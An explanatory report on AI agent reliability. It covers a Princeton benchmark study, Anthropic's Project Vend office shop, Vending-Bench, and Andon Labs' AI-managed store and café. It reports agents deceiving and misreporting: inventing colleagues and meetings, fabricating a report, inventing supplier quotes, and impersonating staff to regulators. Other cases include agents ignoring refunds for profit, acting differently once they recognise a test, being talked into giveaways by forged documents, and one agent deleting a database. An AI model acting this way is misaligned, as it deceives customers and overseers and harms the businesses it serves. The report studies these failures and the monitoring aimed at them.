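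Rewording the questions reduced accuracy more. On GAIA, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost a third of its successes, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash lost 12%. Most of the leading models kept more of their accuracy on τ-bench. The researchers suggest this is because an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often leads to the same result, whereas on GAIA it can start the agent on a different web search and affect every later step.

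Some of the rewordings didn't quite match the originals. In one published example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, and the new version asks about Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out which city is meant. If GPT-4o sometimes made questions easier, it may also have made some harder, and the scores would then partly reflect those changes in difficulty as well as how well the agents handle different wording. Still, the kettle firm's customers will send many untidy emails, and an agent that handles only well-written ones is of limited use.

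### Confidence that doesn't pick out the failures

Recent models are better calibrated, especially Anthropic's Claude models. But on GAIA, recent models are no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures, and some are worse. This ability has generally improved on τ-bench, but from a low level. For most models, excluding low-confidence cases hardly raised the success rate on the rest. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest benefit.

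Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.83 for predictability on τ-bench. It would have scored 0.85 if it had reported 82% confidence, its actual success rate, after every task. Its discrimination score of 0.57 is close to chance. If the kettle firm's owner checked only the refunds such an agent was least confident about, she would catch few more errors than if she picked refunds at random. Differences of a few hundredths mean little, because each model made 130 runs on τ-bench and the better ones failed only about 25 of them.

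### Wrong charges and refunds

The most common rule violation for every model on τ-bench was an incorrect charge or refund, such as refunding more than the customer had paid or giving a credit of the wrong value. Recent models broke fewer rules, and serious violations were rare. Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a rule in 6% of tasks, compared with 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety score was 0.97 because most violations were not severe. But at the same violation rate, the kettle firm's agent would break a rule in 27 of its 450 monthly requests.

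### Would more accuracy be enough?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that making agents more accurate is enough to make them reliable only if accuracy becomes perfect. An agent that never failed would be consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time, but two imperfect agents with the same accuracy can fail in quite different ways. Researchers also keep writing harder tests as models improve. Late-2026 models are far from perfect on long professional tasks. In Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 43.4% and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%.

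The consistency formula partly supports the objection. An agent with an 80% success rate can have an outcome consistency between 0.36 and 1, but the lowest possible score rises to 0.81 at a 95% success rate and 0.96 at 99%. Measuring consistency separately therefore adds little for short jobs that agents nearly always get right. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, a newsletter post by members of the team, accepts that people may be able to tolerate a 1% error rate.

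Harm is different because a high success rate doesn't limit how bad the remaining failures are. Four or five wrong £38 refunds a month would be a nuisance to the kettle firm, but the same number of emails revealing one customer's address to another would be much worse, even though the success rate could be the same.

### Short tests, two scaffolds and an AI judge

The study covers only two benchmarks, and neither involves long-running work. The time limit was ten minutes per task on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so the scores don't measure how reliable an agent is after it has repeatedly summarised its notes. Rabanser and colleagues list reliability over hours or days as a question for future research. τ-bench's maintainers have also marked the original version as outdated and now offer corrected tasks and a banking version, according to systems-analysis.ru's *τ-bench*.

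In late November 2026, the newest model on the tracker was still Gemini 3.5 Flash, from May. GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5 were missing. The final version of the study added four models to those in the preprint. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. The researchers also discovered that some agents could access GAIA's answers during the tests, and they closed the gaps they found before producing the final results.

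The study ran each benchmark with one scaffold, and a different one could change the results considerably. The same group tested Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists success rates of 33% and 42% in two of the group's scaffolds and 78% in Anthropic's Claude Code. Those figures measure accuracy, but a scaffold that more than doubles a model's success rate could plausibly change its consistency as well.

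The safety scores are the weakest part of the evidence. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, read the record of each run and decided whether the agent had broken a rule and how serious the violation was. It may have missed violations or flagged some that didn't occur, and the researchers say they still need to check such scores against human judgements. In customer service, a wrong refund leaves a figure in the record, so it is easier for any judge to identify than an agent giving in too easily to an angry customer.

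The team acknowledges that its choice of scores is partly subjective, but says it fixed the list before running the experiments so that it couldn't choose scores to suit the results. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026), another benchmark, also measures performance across repeated runs, altered tasks and tool failures. How much each score should count also depends on the agent's job. An agent that suggests product names should give different answers each time, so its owner could reasonably ignore its consistency score.

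### Stricter requirements for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues propose that agents with more autonomy should have to be more reliable. If a person has to approve an agent's draft before it takes effect, inconsistency is merely annoying. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may therefore be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it acts without human approval.

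A company could set minimum scores for consistency and safety that an agent must reach before it moves from a closed trial to real use. The researchers also recommend that companies repeat the tests whenever they change the model, its instructions or the scaffold, because even a small change to the instructions can alter an agent's behaviour. They believe such tests could have revealed the weaknesses behind several real failures, including one in which Replit's coding agent deleted a company's database, but they made this judgement in hindsight and did not test the systems involved. Researchers at Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, have since drawn on the study in a submission to NIST, the US standards agency.

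The proposal doesn't include numerical thresholds, and the right ones would depend on the job. The kettle firm's owner might let an agent draft refunds for her approval once it gets four in five right, but demand an error rate below 1% before it pays anyone by itself. To be 95% confident that it meets this standard, she would need about 300 test refunds in a row without an error. Each model's 130 runs on τ-bench would be too few. The test requests would also have to resemble the ones her customers send.

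Passing the tests would still not make the agent safe to run unsupervised. The researchers warn that developers could train agents to score well without fixing their faults, and that companies could use good scores to justify releasing an agent too early. They want human oversight, closed trials and monitoring to continue alongside the tests. Monitoring is particularly important for rare errors, because the owner would need about 3,000 refunds without a serious error to show with the same confidence that one happens less than once in a thousand refunds. That is more than six months of the firm's requests.

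## Project Vend: an AI model runs an office shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic had one of its models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Its partner in the experiment, called Project Vend, was Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of businesses. The shop served real people, whereas in the Princeton study a language model played the airline's customers and no task lasted more than ten minutes. Project Vend continued through the year with newer models and better software. The shop went from heavy losses to steady profits, but customers could still talk the AI into bad deals.

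### A month of losses

The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it under the name Claudius. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, published in June 2025, the agent was told to make a profit from popular products and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It could search the web, change prices at the checkout and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace chat service. It also kept notes, because a month of messages would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs' staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and, without telling the agent, played the wholesaler.

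Claudius did some of this well. When someone asked for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, it quickly found two suppliers, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But it was bad at making money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sells for $15 online, Claudius only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. For a time, it told people to send payments to an account it had made up.

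The steepest loss came from tungsten cubes. An employee asked for one as a joke, others wanted them too, and Claudius quoted prices without researching what the cubes cost. It then bought many cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to people who pressed for them, let others use the codes to reduce prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away, including a cube. One employee asked why it offered Anthropic's staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed that this was a problem and said it would scrap the codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic counts memory among the agent's main difficulties, so the decision may have dropped out of the text it was working from.

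### The agent that claimed to be human

On the afternoon of March 31, Claudius mentioned a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs about restocking. Nobody called Sarah worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' fictional address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Staff objected that a language model can't wear clothes, and Claudius tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security team.

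It was April Fool's Day, and Claudius used the date to explain its behavior. In its notes, it recorded a meeting with security that never took place, where it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as a joke. Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

Anthropic doesn't know what caused the episode. The set-up did contain some deceptions, such as telling the agent it was using email when it was on Slack, but nobody has shown that they were the cause. One episode in one month is a poor guide to how often agents get confused like this, but it does show how the error grew. Claudius invented a colleague, then a contract signing, and by morning was claiming to wear clothes. Its recovery depended on another invention, an April Fools' Day explanation, so the confusion might have lasted longer on any other date.

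### Better tools and an AI manager

A second report with the same title, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), covers the shop up to December. Claude Sonnet 4, and later Sonnet 4.5, had replaced the original model. The business had a second machine in San Francisco and branches in New York and London.

Anthropic gave Claudius a system for tracking customers and orders, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and an inventory list that always showed what it had paid for each item. Claudius could also set itself reminders and create payment links, so that customers paid before it ordered anything. It still couldn't pay suppliers itself, so a person had to check every purchase.

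Two more agents joined Claudius. Clothius designed and ordered merchandise such as T-shirts and hats. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, was meant to set targets for Claudius and stop it from giving the stock away. After a day with $408.75 in revenue, Cash told Claudius to "build the empire". In the same message, Cash said the shop had taken $2,649.20 towards a $15,000 quarterly target and was $12,287.25 short, but the actual shortfall was $12,350.80.

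The shop had large losses in April and May 2025 but made a profit every week from October, according to Anthropic's chart of weekly results, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*.

It is much less clear that Cash, the chief executive, helped the shop make money, and Anthropic suspects that the shop did so in spite of Cash. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds and credits cost more per customer, since a 25% discount on a $4 snack costs the shop $1, whereas a refund costs the full $4. Anthropic gives only the proportional changes, which don't show whether the total value of these favours rose or fell. Cash also turned down more than a hundred requests from Claudius to treat a customer leniently, but approved about eight times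 as many.

### Why procedures seemed to help

Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow a procedure before quoting a price. In phase one, when someone asked for a cube, Claudius replied immediately. Its context window contained an eager customer's request but no supplier's quote, so it is not surprising that it priced too low. In phase two, it had to look up the cost and delivery time first. Its prices went up, its delivery estimates got longer, and both became more realistic.

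The inventory list helped in a similar way. It kept the purchase cost in front of the agent, which no longer had to remember to look for it or find it among weeks of notes. Taking payment before ordering removed a different risk, that the shop would be left with a cube it had bought for someone who then haggled or lost interest.

Anthropic also credits the separation of roles, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink while Clothius handled custom products. That is plausible, since each agent had fewer kinds of request to deal with. But the merchandise also benefited from a laser etching machine that Andon Labs bought, which made it much easier to profit from engraved cubes. And Clothius still priced some products badly. According to The Decoder, stress balls earned margins of over 40%, while hats sold at a loss of about 50%.

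A customer could try to talk the agent out of the price check, as with any instruction. The human check on purchases was harder to get around. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) covers seven vending machines that the company had installed in the offices of AI and related businesses by August 2025. At one of them, someone impersonating an Andon Labs employee persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, but the shop never ordered any, because a person had to approve the purchase.

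But an agent can lose money without buying anything. Another agent on the network offered $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for a thousand of these, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit for $1,000. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of the credit. Limits on purchases don't prevent deals like this, but a checkout system that refused to issue credit for less than its face value would.

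### A supervisor with the same blind spots

Claudius and its supervisor, Seymour Cash, ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic gives as the reason they shared so many weaknesses. A supervisor can catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself. Suppose each model wrongly approves one bad request in five. If their mistakes are unrelated, one bad request in 25 gets past both, but if they approve exactly the same bad requests, one in five still gets through.

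The approval figures fit this explanation but don't prove it, because some of the 800 or more requests that Cash approved may have been reasonable, such as a refund for an item that never arrived.

Using a different company's model as the supervisor might help, though perhaps not by much. Andon Labs tried six models in its machines and found all of its agents too eager to please. Giving the supervisor different information would probably help more. Cash often depended on what Claudius passed on, so if a customer had misled Claudius, Cash started with the same false information. A supervisor that could check claims against the staff directory or the company's official records would at least have a chance of noticing false ones.

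Anthropic's staff sometimes came in to find that the two agents had been chatting with each other all night, in one case for nearly 13 hours, about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic eventually brought these conversations under control with firmer instructions. Andon Labs observed the same habit in its own machines, where agents' messages to each other were consistently wordier and less professional than their messages to customers. Once, when Andon Labs' staff took more than half an hour to respond about some refunds, an agent acting as chief executive filled its notes with declarations of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many meaningless tasks.

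Andon Labs also uses AI models as monitors, which have no authority over the shop and report problems to people. The monitors read an agent's messages in short, overlapping stretches to keep costs down. They can spot an obviously harmful message, but they often can't tell whether the agent is telling the truth, because the facts needed to check are elsewhere in the record. The company therefore has a reasoning model periodically review longer stretches, which catches more problems, but only after they have happened.

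### A false election and an illegal onion contract

Claudius was more businesslike in phase two when customers were honest with it, but it remained easy to fool. While the staff were voting on a name for the chief executive, an employee named Mihir suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague claimed that their whole part of the company had voted for it. Claudius accepted this without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to give the job back to Seymour Cash.

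Another employee asked to lock in a price for a large quantity of onions to be delivered in January. Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions directly in January, and whichever side had gained from the change in price would pay the difference to the other. This is a futures contract, and a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Neither agent had objected. A second employee happened to know about the law, and Cash cancelled the deal.

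When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Again, a member of staff intervened, telling the agent that it had no authority to hire anyone.

None of the new tools would have caught these mistakes, because an agent can't learn whether a contract is legal by looking up a product's cost. The shop relied on customers to notice them and point them out. An ordinary shop can't count on that, particularly when the customer stands to gain from a mistake.

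### Three weeks in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* try both versions of the shop. Joanna Stern, who restocked the machine, describes the test in an article that the Greek newspaper To Vima also published. Claudius started with $1,000 and could make purchases of up to $80 by itself, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine*.

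The first version, on Sonnet 3.7, was strict while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One exchanged more than 140 messages with Claudius to convince it that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and Claudius declared a free-for-all meant to last a day. Another cited an invented company rule and demanded that Claudius stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also agreed to buy a PlayStation 5, some wine and a live fish, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red, though the newsroom later returned the PlayStation. The console must have cost far more than $80, so a person presumably approved it. If so, the human check that had stopped the $5 MacBooks was less reliable than it seemed.

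After a week, the journalists got the second version, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash. For a while it refused to lower its prices. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged company documents, including minutes in which a board suspended the chief executive's powers and all selling for profit. Claudius told Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash gave in and made everything free again.

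Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius may have lost track of its goals as its context window filled up. That could have contributed, but *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), a simulation of the same kind of business, found no clear link between when an agent's context window filled up and when it failed. The forged minutes would also have been a problem even with a perfect memory, because Claudius had no independent way to find out who was on the board. Anthropic also said that the model in the shop had fewer safeguards than the models its customers use, so the newsroom results may overstate how easily those models could be manipulated.

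### What made the shop profitable?

Project Vend had no control group. The model, the instructions, the tools, the number of agents and the number of shops all changed within a few months, and Anthropic notes that there was no clear boundary between the phases. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025, just before the run of profitable weeks began. The improvement may have come from the new model, the procedures, or both.

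Customer behavior changed too, as Anthropic's employees grew tired of pestering Claudius for discounts. That would have raised profits even if the agent had stayed the same. These customers were unusual because they knew a lot about language models, found the shop funny and had little to lose if it failed. Andon Labs values the free stress-testing, though it accepts that such people make its tests less realistic. A shop in a railway station would probably get fewer forged documents and requests for tungsten, but it might get more customers who exploit a mistake without telling anyone.

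The newsroom came closest to a fair comparison because the same journalists tried both versions, though they had a week's practice before trying the second. Both versions ended up giving everything away, which suggests that the improvements did little to protect the shop from determined liars. Anthropic could have learned more from its branches by, for example, introducing the price check in London a month before New York and changing nothing else.

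### The simulated shop

Andon Labs built Vending-Bench before the office shop opened. In the original version, from February 2025, an agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee for a simulated vending machine. One run takes more than 20 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made money in most runs. But every model went wrong in some runs because it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered.

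The meltdowns in the simulation foreshadowed what happened in the office on March 31, but the simulated profits were misleading. Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually made money in the simulation, while the newer Sonnet 3.7 lost money in the shop. The most likely reason is that the shop's customers pressed for discounts, and Petersson's list of the agent's tasks doesn't include refusing them.

Andon Labs then used its experience with real machines to make the simulation harder. In *Vending-Bench 2*, suppliers overcharge or go out of business, deliveries arrive late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. An agent starts with $500, and its score is its bank balance after a simulated year. The table combines results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), published in September, with two scores that the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in November in *AI开售货机一年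 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Average balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | $16,484 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | $9,628 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |

These are large profits on $500, but Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000, nearly four times the best score. Running the models for a simulated year also costs $104 in fees for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for GPT-6 Astra.

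Some models now recognise the test. 新智元 reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the Vending-Bench paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a set-up. It placed only small orders, which ruled out wholesale prices, and it paid about 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Still, a model that suspects its customers are fake may treat them differently from real ones, which makes its score a worse guide to how it would run a real shop.

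Andon Labs has since opened a real store and a café, where AI managers direct human staff, and has begun letting models start their own businesses with real money. In December 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* listed 15 of these businesses, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes. All 15 had lost money, $2,742 in total, and together they had made 12 sales. New businesses often lose money at first, and these had to find their own customers, whereas Claudius's customers already worked in the office. However, the simulation also leaves out the work of finding customers.

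### Was the agent too helpful?

Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems arose because its models, trained to be helpful, made decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice". Most of Claudius's mistakes favoured the customer. Andon Labs saw the same tendency in its other agents, some of which made things up to satisfy requests. When an Andon Labs employee asked one agent for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, the agent wrote a summary of the report's findings and supplied a link to it.

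Helpfulness doesn't explain all of Claudius's mistakes. It turned down $100 for a $15 pack of Irn-Bru and invented a payment account, neither of which pleased customers. It could also refuse requests, as it did when asked for harmful goods. Some of its generosity probably came from not knowing what things cost. Anthropic didn't retrain the model to be a shopkeeper between the phases, but its pricing improved once it had newer models, better tools and a rule to check first.

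Recent models have the opposite fault in the simulation, which complicates the explanation further. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 paid its customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs of a competitive version of Vending-Bench. In one run it reasoned that it could save money by ignoring their emails, since there was no clear penalty. Opus 5.5 also refused refunds, and it invented rival quotes to get better prices from suppliers.

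Anthropic trains these models to be helpful as well. One difference is that under their instructions in the simulation, only the final bank balance counts. In the office, Claudius had a general instruction to make a profit, and colleagues kept asking it for favours. An agent that tries to please whoever presses it hardest would therefore behave differently in the two settings.

An agent that gives in to the strongest demands would refuse refunds in the simulation, where those demands came from the operator, and hand out tungsten cubes in the office, where they came from customers. That would fit the results, but the newer models may simply behave differently. Having Opus 5 run the office fridge with Claudius's old instructions would help show which explanation is right.

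A shopkeeper agent doesn't seem to need to be ruthless to make money. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds, compared with Opus 5's $8.54 in the same games, and still won. Andon Labs also reports that GPT-6 Astra, which has the second-highest balance in the table, never lied.

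## Andon Market and Andon Café: AI managers with human staff

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, each with an AI agent as manager and people as staff. Andon Labs, which had been Anthropic's partner in the office shop, said in its launch post that vending machines had become too easy for the best models (quoted in Feedbagel's *Andon Labs Gives AI Control of San Francisco Retail Store*). The new agents had to hire and supervise employees, apply for permits and deal with suppliers who hadn't agreed to take part in an experiment. They also worked long enough to lose track of their own rules and orders.

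### A boutique and a coffee shop

Andon Labs took a three-year lease in San Francisco's Cow Hollow neighbourhood and told an agent called Luna to open a shop there and make a profit. Luna had a $100,000 budget, a company credit card and internet access. Luna designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna watches the shop through security cameras and deals with people by email and phone. The shop, Andon Market, sells books, candles, prints and games. Its human staff greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

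The shop more likely opened on April 10 than on April 1, the date given by Pirate Wires (2026). Andon Labs published its launch post on Thursday, April 9, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. NBC News, which interviewed one of the founders before the grand opening, reported that the shop was open that Friday. April 1 may be when the staff started work.

The café is at Norrbackagatan 48 in Stockholm (Petersson, *Andon Labs deploys AI agent to autonomously run a café in Stockholm*). Its manager, an agent called Mona, first ran on Google's Gemini. The café opened on April 18, according to Business Today (2026). A screen in the café shows Mona's spending since March 15, presumably because it was already buying equipment by then.

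The names Luna and Mona refer to jobs rather than to particular models. SFist (2026) reports that Luna started on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. By August it was running on Claude Opus 4.8, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026), although The Next Web still named the older model. A photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) shows Claude Fable 5.2 on the shop's screen in early December. Andon Labs had also moved Mona from Gemini to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by June. The two cases therefore show what happens to a business when an agent has to rely on its records for eight months, rather than how one model performs over that time.

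### Permits, staff and suppliers

Both agents were good at tasks that consisted of a clear request and a reply. Mona obtained permits, put together a short menu and interviewed job candidates by phone, according to Pulse's *Inside the Stockholm Cafe Managed Entirely by Gemini*. It also found a coffee bean supplier. Luna negotiated with suppliers and placed the orders itself.

Mona applied for an outdoor seating permit through a police website that did not require BankID, the electronic identity people in Sweden use to sign in to official services. An agent has no BankID, so it can complete only procedures that don't require one. The police sent the first application back, but Mona eventually got the permit.

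Both agents hired sensibly on the whole. About 30 people applied to be a barista at the café, including some with PhDs and some who worked in technology. Mona chose Kajetan Grzelczak, who told Nextgov/FCW that he had made coffee for four years (*Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop*, 2026). Luna turned down computer science students with no retail experience. But Luna offered some people work after a single phone call of five to 15 minutes, and one of its hires was late for most shifts.

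According to *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name on Andon Market's website, Luna makes dozens of decisions a day, most of them without human input. Luna refers a decision to "the Board" when a tool is broken or it is unsure about strategy. The post answers sceptics who suspected a stunt, so it isn't neutral evidence. Because Luna asks for help only when it notices a problem, it won't ask about a rule it has lost track of, and this weakness soon mattered.

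### The handbook Luna stopped using

Luna wrote an employee handbook six days before it hired anyone. Under the handbook, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and continued lateness could lead to dismissal. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. According to TechFeed, a Japanese site that summarises The Decoder's report on the published logs, the worker once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. Luna formally recorded only six of the late arrivals and let the other 11 pass.

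The worker was on time for only six shifts, so the third late arrival came no later than the ninth shift. If those nine shifts fell within 30 days and the lateness was unexcused, Luna should have given a formal warning while at least 14 shifts remained.

Luna still had the handbook and found it when Andon Labs' staff told it to do a "deep memory search", but it had stopped looking on its own. The full text of the policy was in Luna's context window when it wrote it, and orders, emails and rotas would have pushed it out over the next few weeks. When the worker apologised for being late, the rule was no longer in the window, so a friendly reply was the obvious response. A human manager who forgets the details of a policy usually remembers that it exists and looks it up. If Luna's summaries of its work didn't mention the handbook at all, nothing would have prompted it to search.

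Each pardon may also have made the next more likely, because Luna's recent records would have shown it accepting apologies. Andon Labs considers the lapse typical of current agents, which follow direct instructions well but are poor at remembering things for months and at acting unprompted.

A simple program could have prevented this by comparing the rota with each person's arrival times, counting late arrivals and sending Luna the relevant paragraph of the handbook after the third. Luna could still have excused someone whose bus was cancelled, but it would have had the rule in its context when it decided.

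### Did Luna warn the worker?

The Next Web reports that Luna spent months giving progressive warnings and arranging extra training before the dismissal. The Star describes Luna as a lenient manager that routinely forgave the worker's lateness. The published logs fit The Star's account better. According to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*, an Andon Labs staff member had to tell Luna that the worker had already received warnings. Luna had first recommended a formal warning and moved to dismissal only after further prompting.

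Luna may still have given informal warnings, and it could have lost track of those as well as the handbook. Either way, it took the word of someone in the conversation for a fact that could decide whether an employee kept their job. The claim was presumably true, but the office shop's agents had accepted false claims in the same way.

Luna's leniency also complicates the case against the worker. The handbook counted only unexcused late arrivals, and an employee whose manager lets 11 of them pass without comment could reasonably conclude that the manager doesn't mind. A worker has little chance to improve if the manager ignores the rule for months and then starts to enforce it. However, the logs also contain complaints about personal snacks bought on the company card, ignored instructions and absences from the shop floor.

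Andon Labs replayed the situation with other models. The most advanced ones reached the same decision as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. The replays are useful evidence of what a model decides when someone gives it the rule and the record, but they don't show whether another model would have remembered the handbook in May.

### Orders that dropped out of memory

Mona lost track of orders in a similar way. The news agency AP (2026) reports that Mona reordered goods once its earlier orders had left its context window. Suppose Mona orders napkins on Monday for delivery on Friday. By Wednesday, messages from baristas and suppliers have pushed that order out of the window. When a barista mentions that napkins are running low, Mona orders them again, and the café ends up with twice as many as it needs.

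An inventory list like the office shop's would help if it also included orders that haven't arrived yet. A larger context window would only delay the problem.

Some of Mona's strange purchases had nothing to do with memory. In the first week it ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas said they couldn't cook them, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they told it the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes kept spoiling, so it bought 22.5 kg of canned ones for the sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases, including 6,000 napkins and 3,000 nitrile gloves, where customers could see them, on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame". Luna made similar mistakes, such as ordering 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom. It then put 999 of them on sale.

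By the time Nextgov/FCW visited in June, Mona was running on GPT-5.5 and asking the staff to check supplies down to the box. Yet most of the menu was unavailable, and there were no cinnamon buns because Mona hadn't ordered any. It had also booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday, when the driver had no key, no door code and nowhere to leave the boxes. Frequent checks can help an agent track its stock, but they don't help it remember to tell staff about an event.

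### Working for Luna and Mona

Neither agent seems to have been a harsh boss. A part-time employee at the San Francisco shop told Pirate Wires that it was "the easiest job I've ever had" and called his manager "a damn near non-entity". He had little reason to object to the dismissal, since he found his colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more about Luna's failure to run the shop profitably.

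The employees had to work around the agents' mistakes. Luna lost the staff rota and emailed everyone to ask whether somebody could come in. SFist says this happened on opening day, and The Next Web says the day after. In Stockholm, Mona messaged the baristas at all hours, although Pulse notes that workers are supposed to be able to disconnect outside their shifts. An agent doesn't get tired and stop writing in the evening, but its operator could easily hold non-urgent messages until the next shift.

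The staff could influence small decisions. When Grzelczak asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona looked up the price and bought a cheaper cold plate. When he pointed out that sandwiches made in advance were going off before anyone bought them, it agreed to stop. He found the earlier Mona relaxed and open to ideas, but later it asked why a table hadn't ordered buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. He attributed the difference to the new model, which he believed Andon Labs had installed to compare it with the old one. A company that replaces an AI manager's model should probably tell the staff beforehand, because the manager's temperament can change overnight.

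Giving the agent control of sales also left the shop with no fallback. John Torous and Jill Noorily, who work in a hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy something in June. Customers had to order through Luna on a wired telephone, but Luna was offline, and the employee on duty wasn't authorised to accept any kind of payment. They then exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks. Luna sent payment links that didn't work, and it sometimes didn't reply. Their mugs eventually arrived broken. The harm came from limits on the human employee, not from limits on the agent's access, which are usually good practice. A card reader behind the counter would have avoided most of it.

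### Mistakes that cost other people time

Andon Labs paid for the eggs, but some of Mona's mistakes also took up other people's time. A police official had to read and return Mona's first application for outdoor seating, which included a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. When Mona made a mistake in an order, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to change or cancel the order. A supplier who receives several of these in a week has to interrupt other work each time, and may ignore a real emergency later.

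Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. This is arguably worse than the bad sketch, because the officials could not know who was writing and the employees might have had to answer for statements they hadn't made. An operator can prevent some of this by having the scaffold add the agent's name to every email, whatever the model writes, though the text could still contain a false claim.

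Luna sometimes did not tell job candidates that it was an AI unless they asked. It reasoned that this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". One man it hired told NBC News that he had been wary because job sites have so many AI scams, and that he came away impressed and "a little jarred". Mona disclosed in the first line of its advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. The café still found an experienced barista, which suggests Luna's fear was exaggerated. Disclosure may have attracted some applicants who were mainly curious about AI, but Mona screened them out.

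Andon Labs itself publicised Luna's silence, according to daily.dev's summary of the launch post, *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*. Publicising it helps other companies avoid the problem, but it came too late for the people who had already been interviewed.

### The accounts in autumn

Neither business had made a profit by autumn. The café earned 44,000 kronor in its first two weeks. When Nextgov/FCW visited in June, the café had 18,486 kronor left from a starting budget of 300,000, so its balance had fallen by about 94% in less than three months. Much of the early spending was on one-time setup costs, according to Daily Sabah, so the fall in the balance overstates the café's trading losses. AP had put the original budget at just over $21,000 and Nextgov/FCW put it at about $28,000, so Andon Labs may have added money.

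Setup costs can't explain the results in November. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days that month. If the average purchase was 100 kronor, the café took in less than 1,000 kronor on those days, under a third of its early average. On many days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded the café's revenue, even before rent, wages or coffee.

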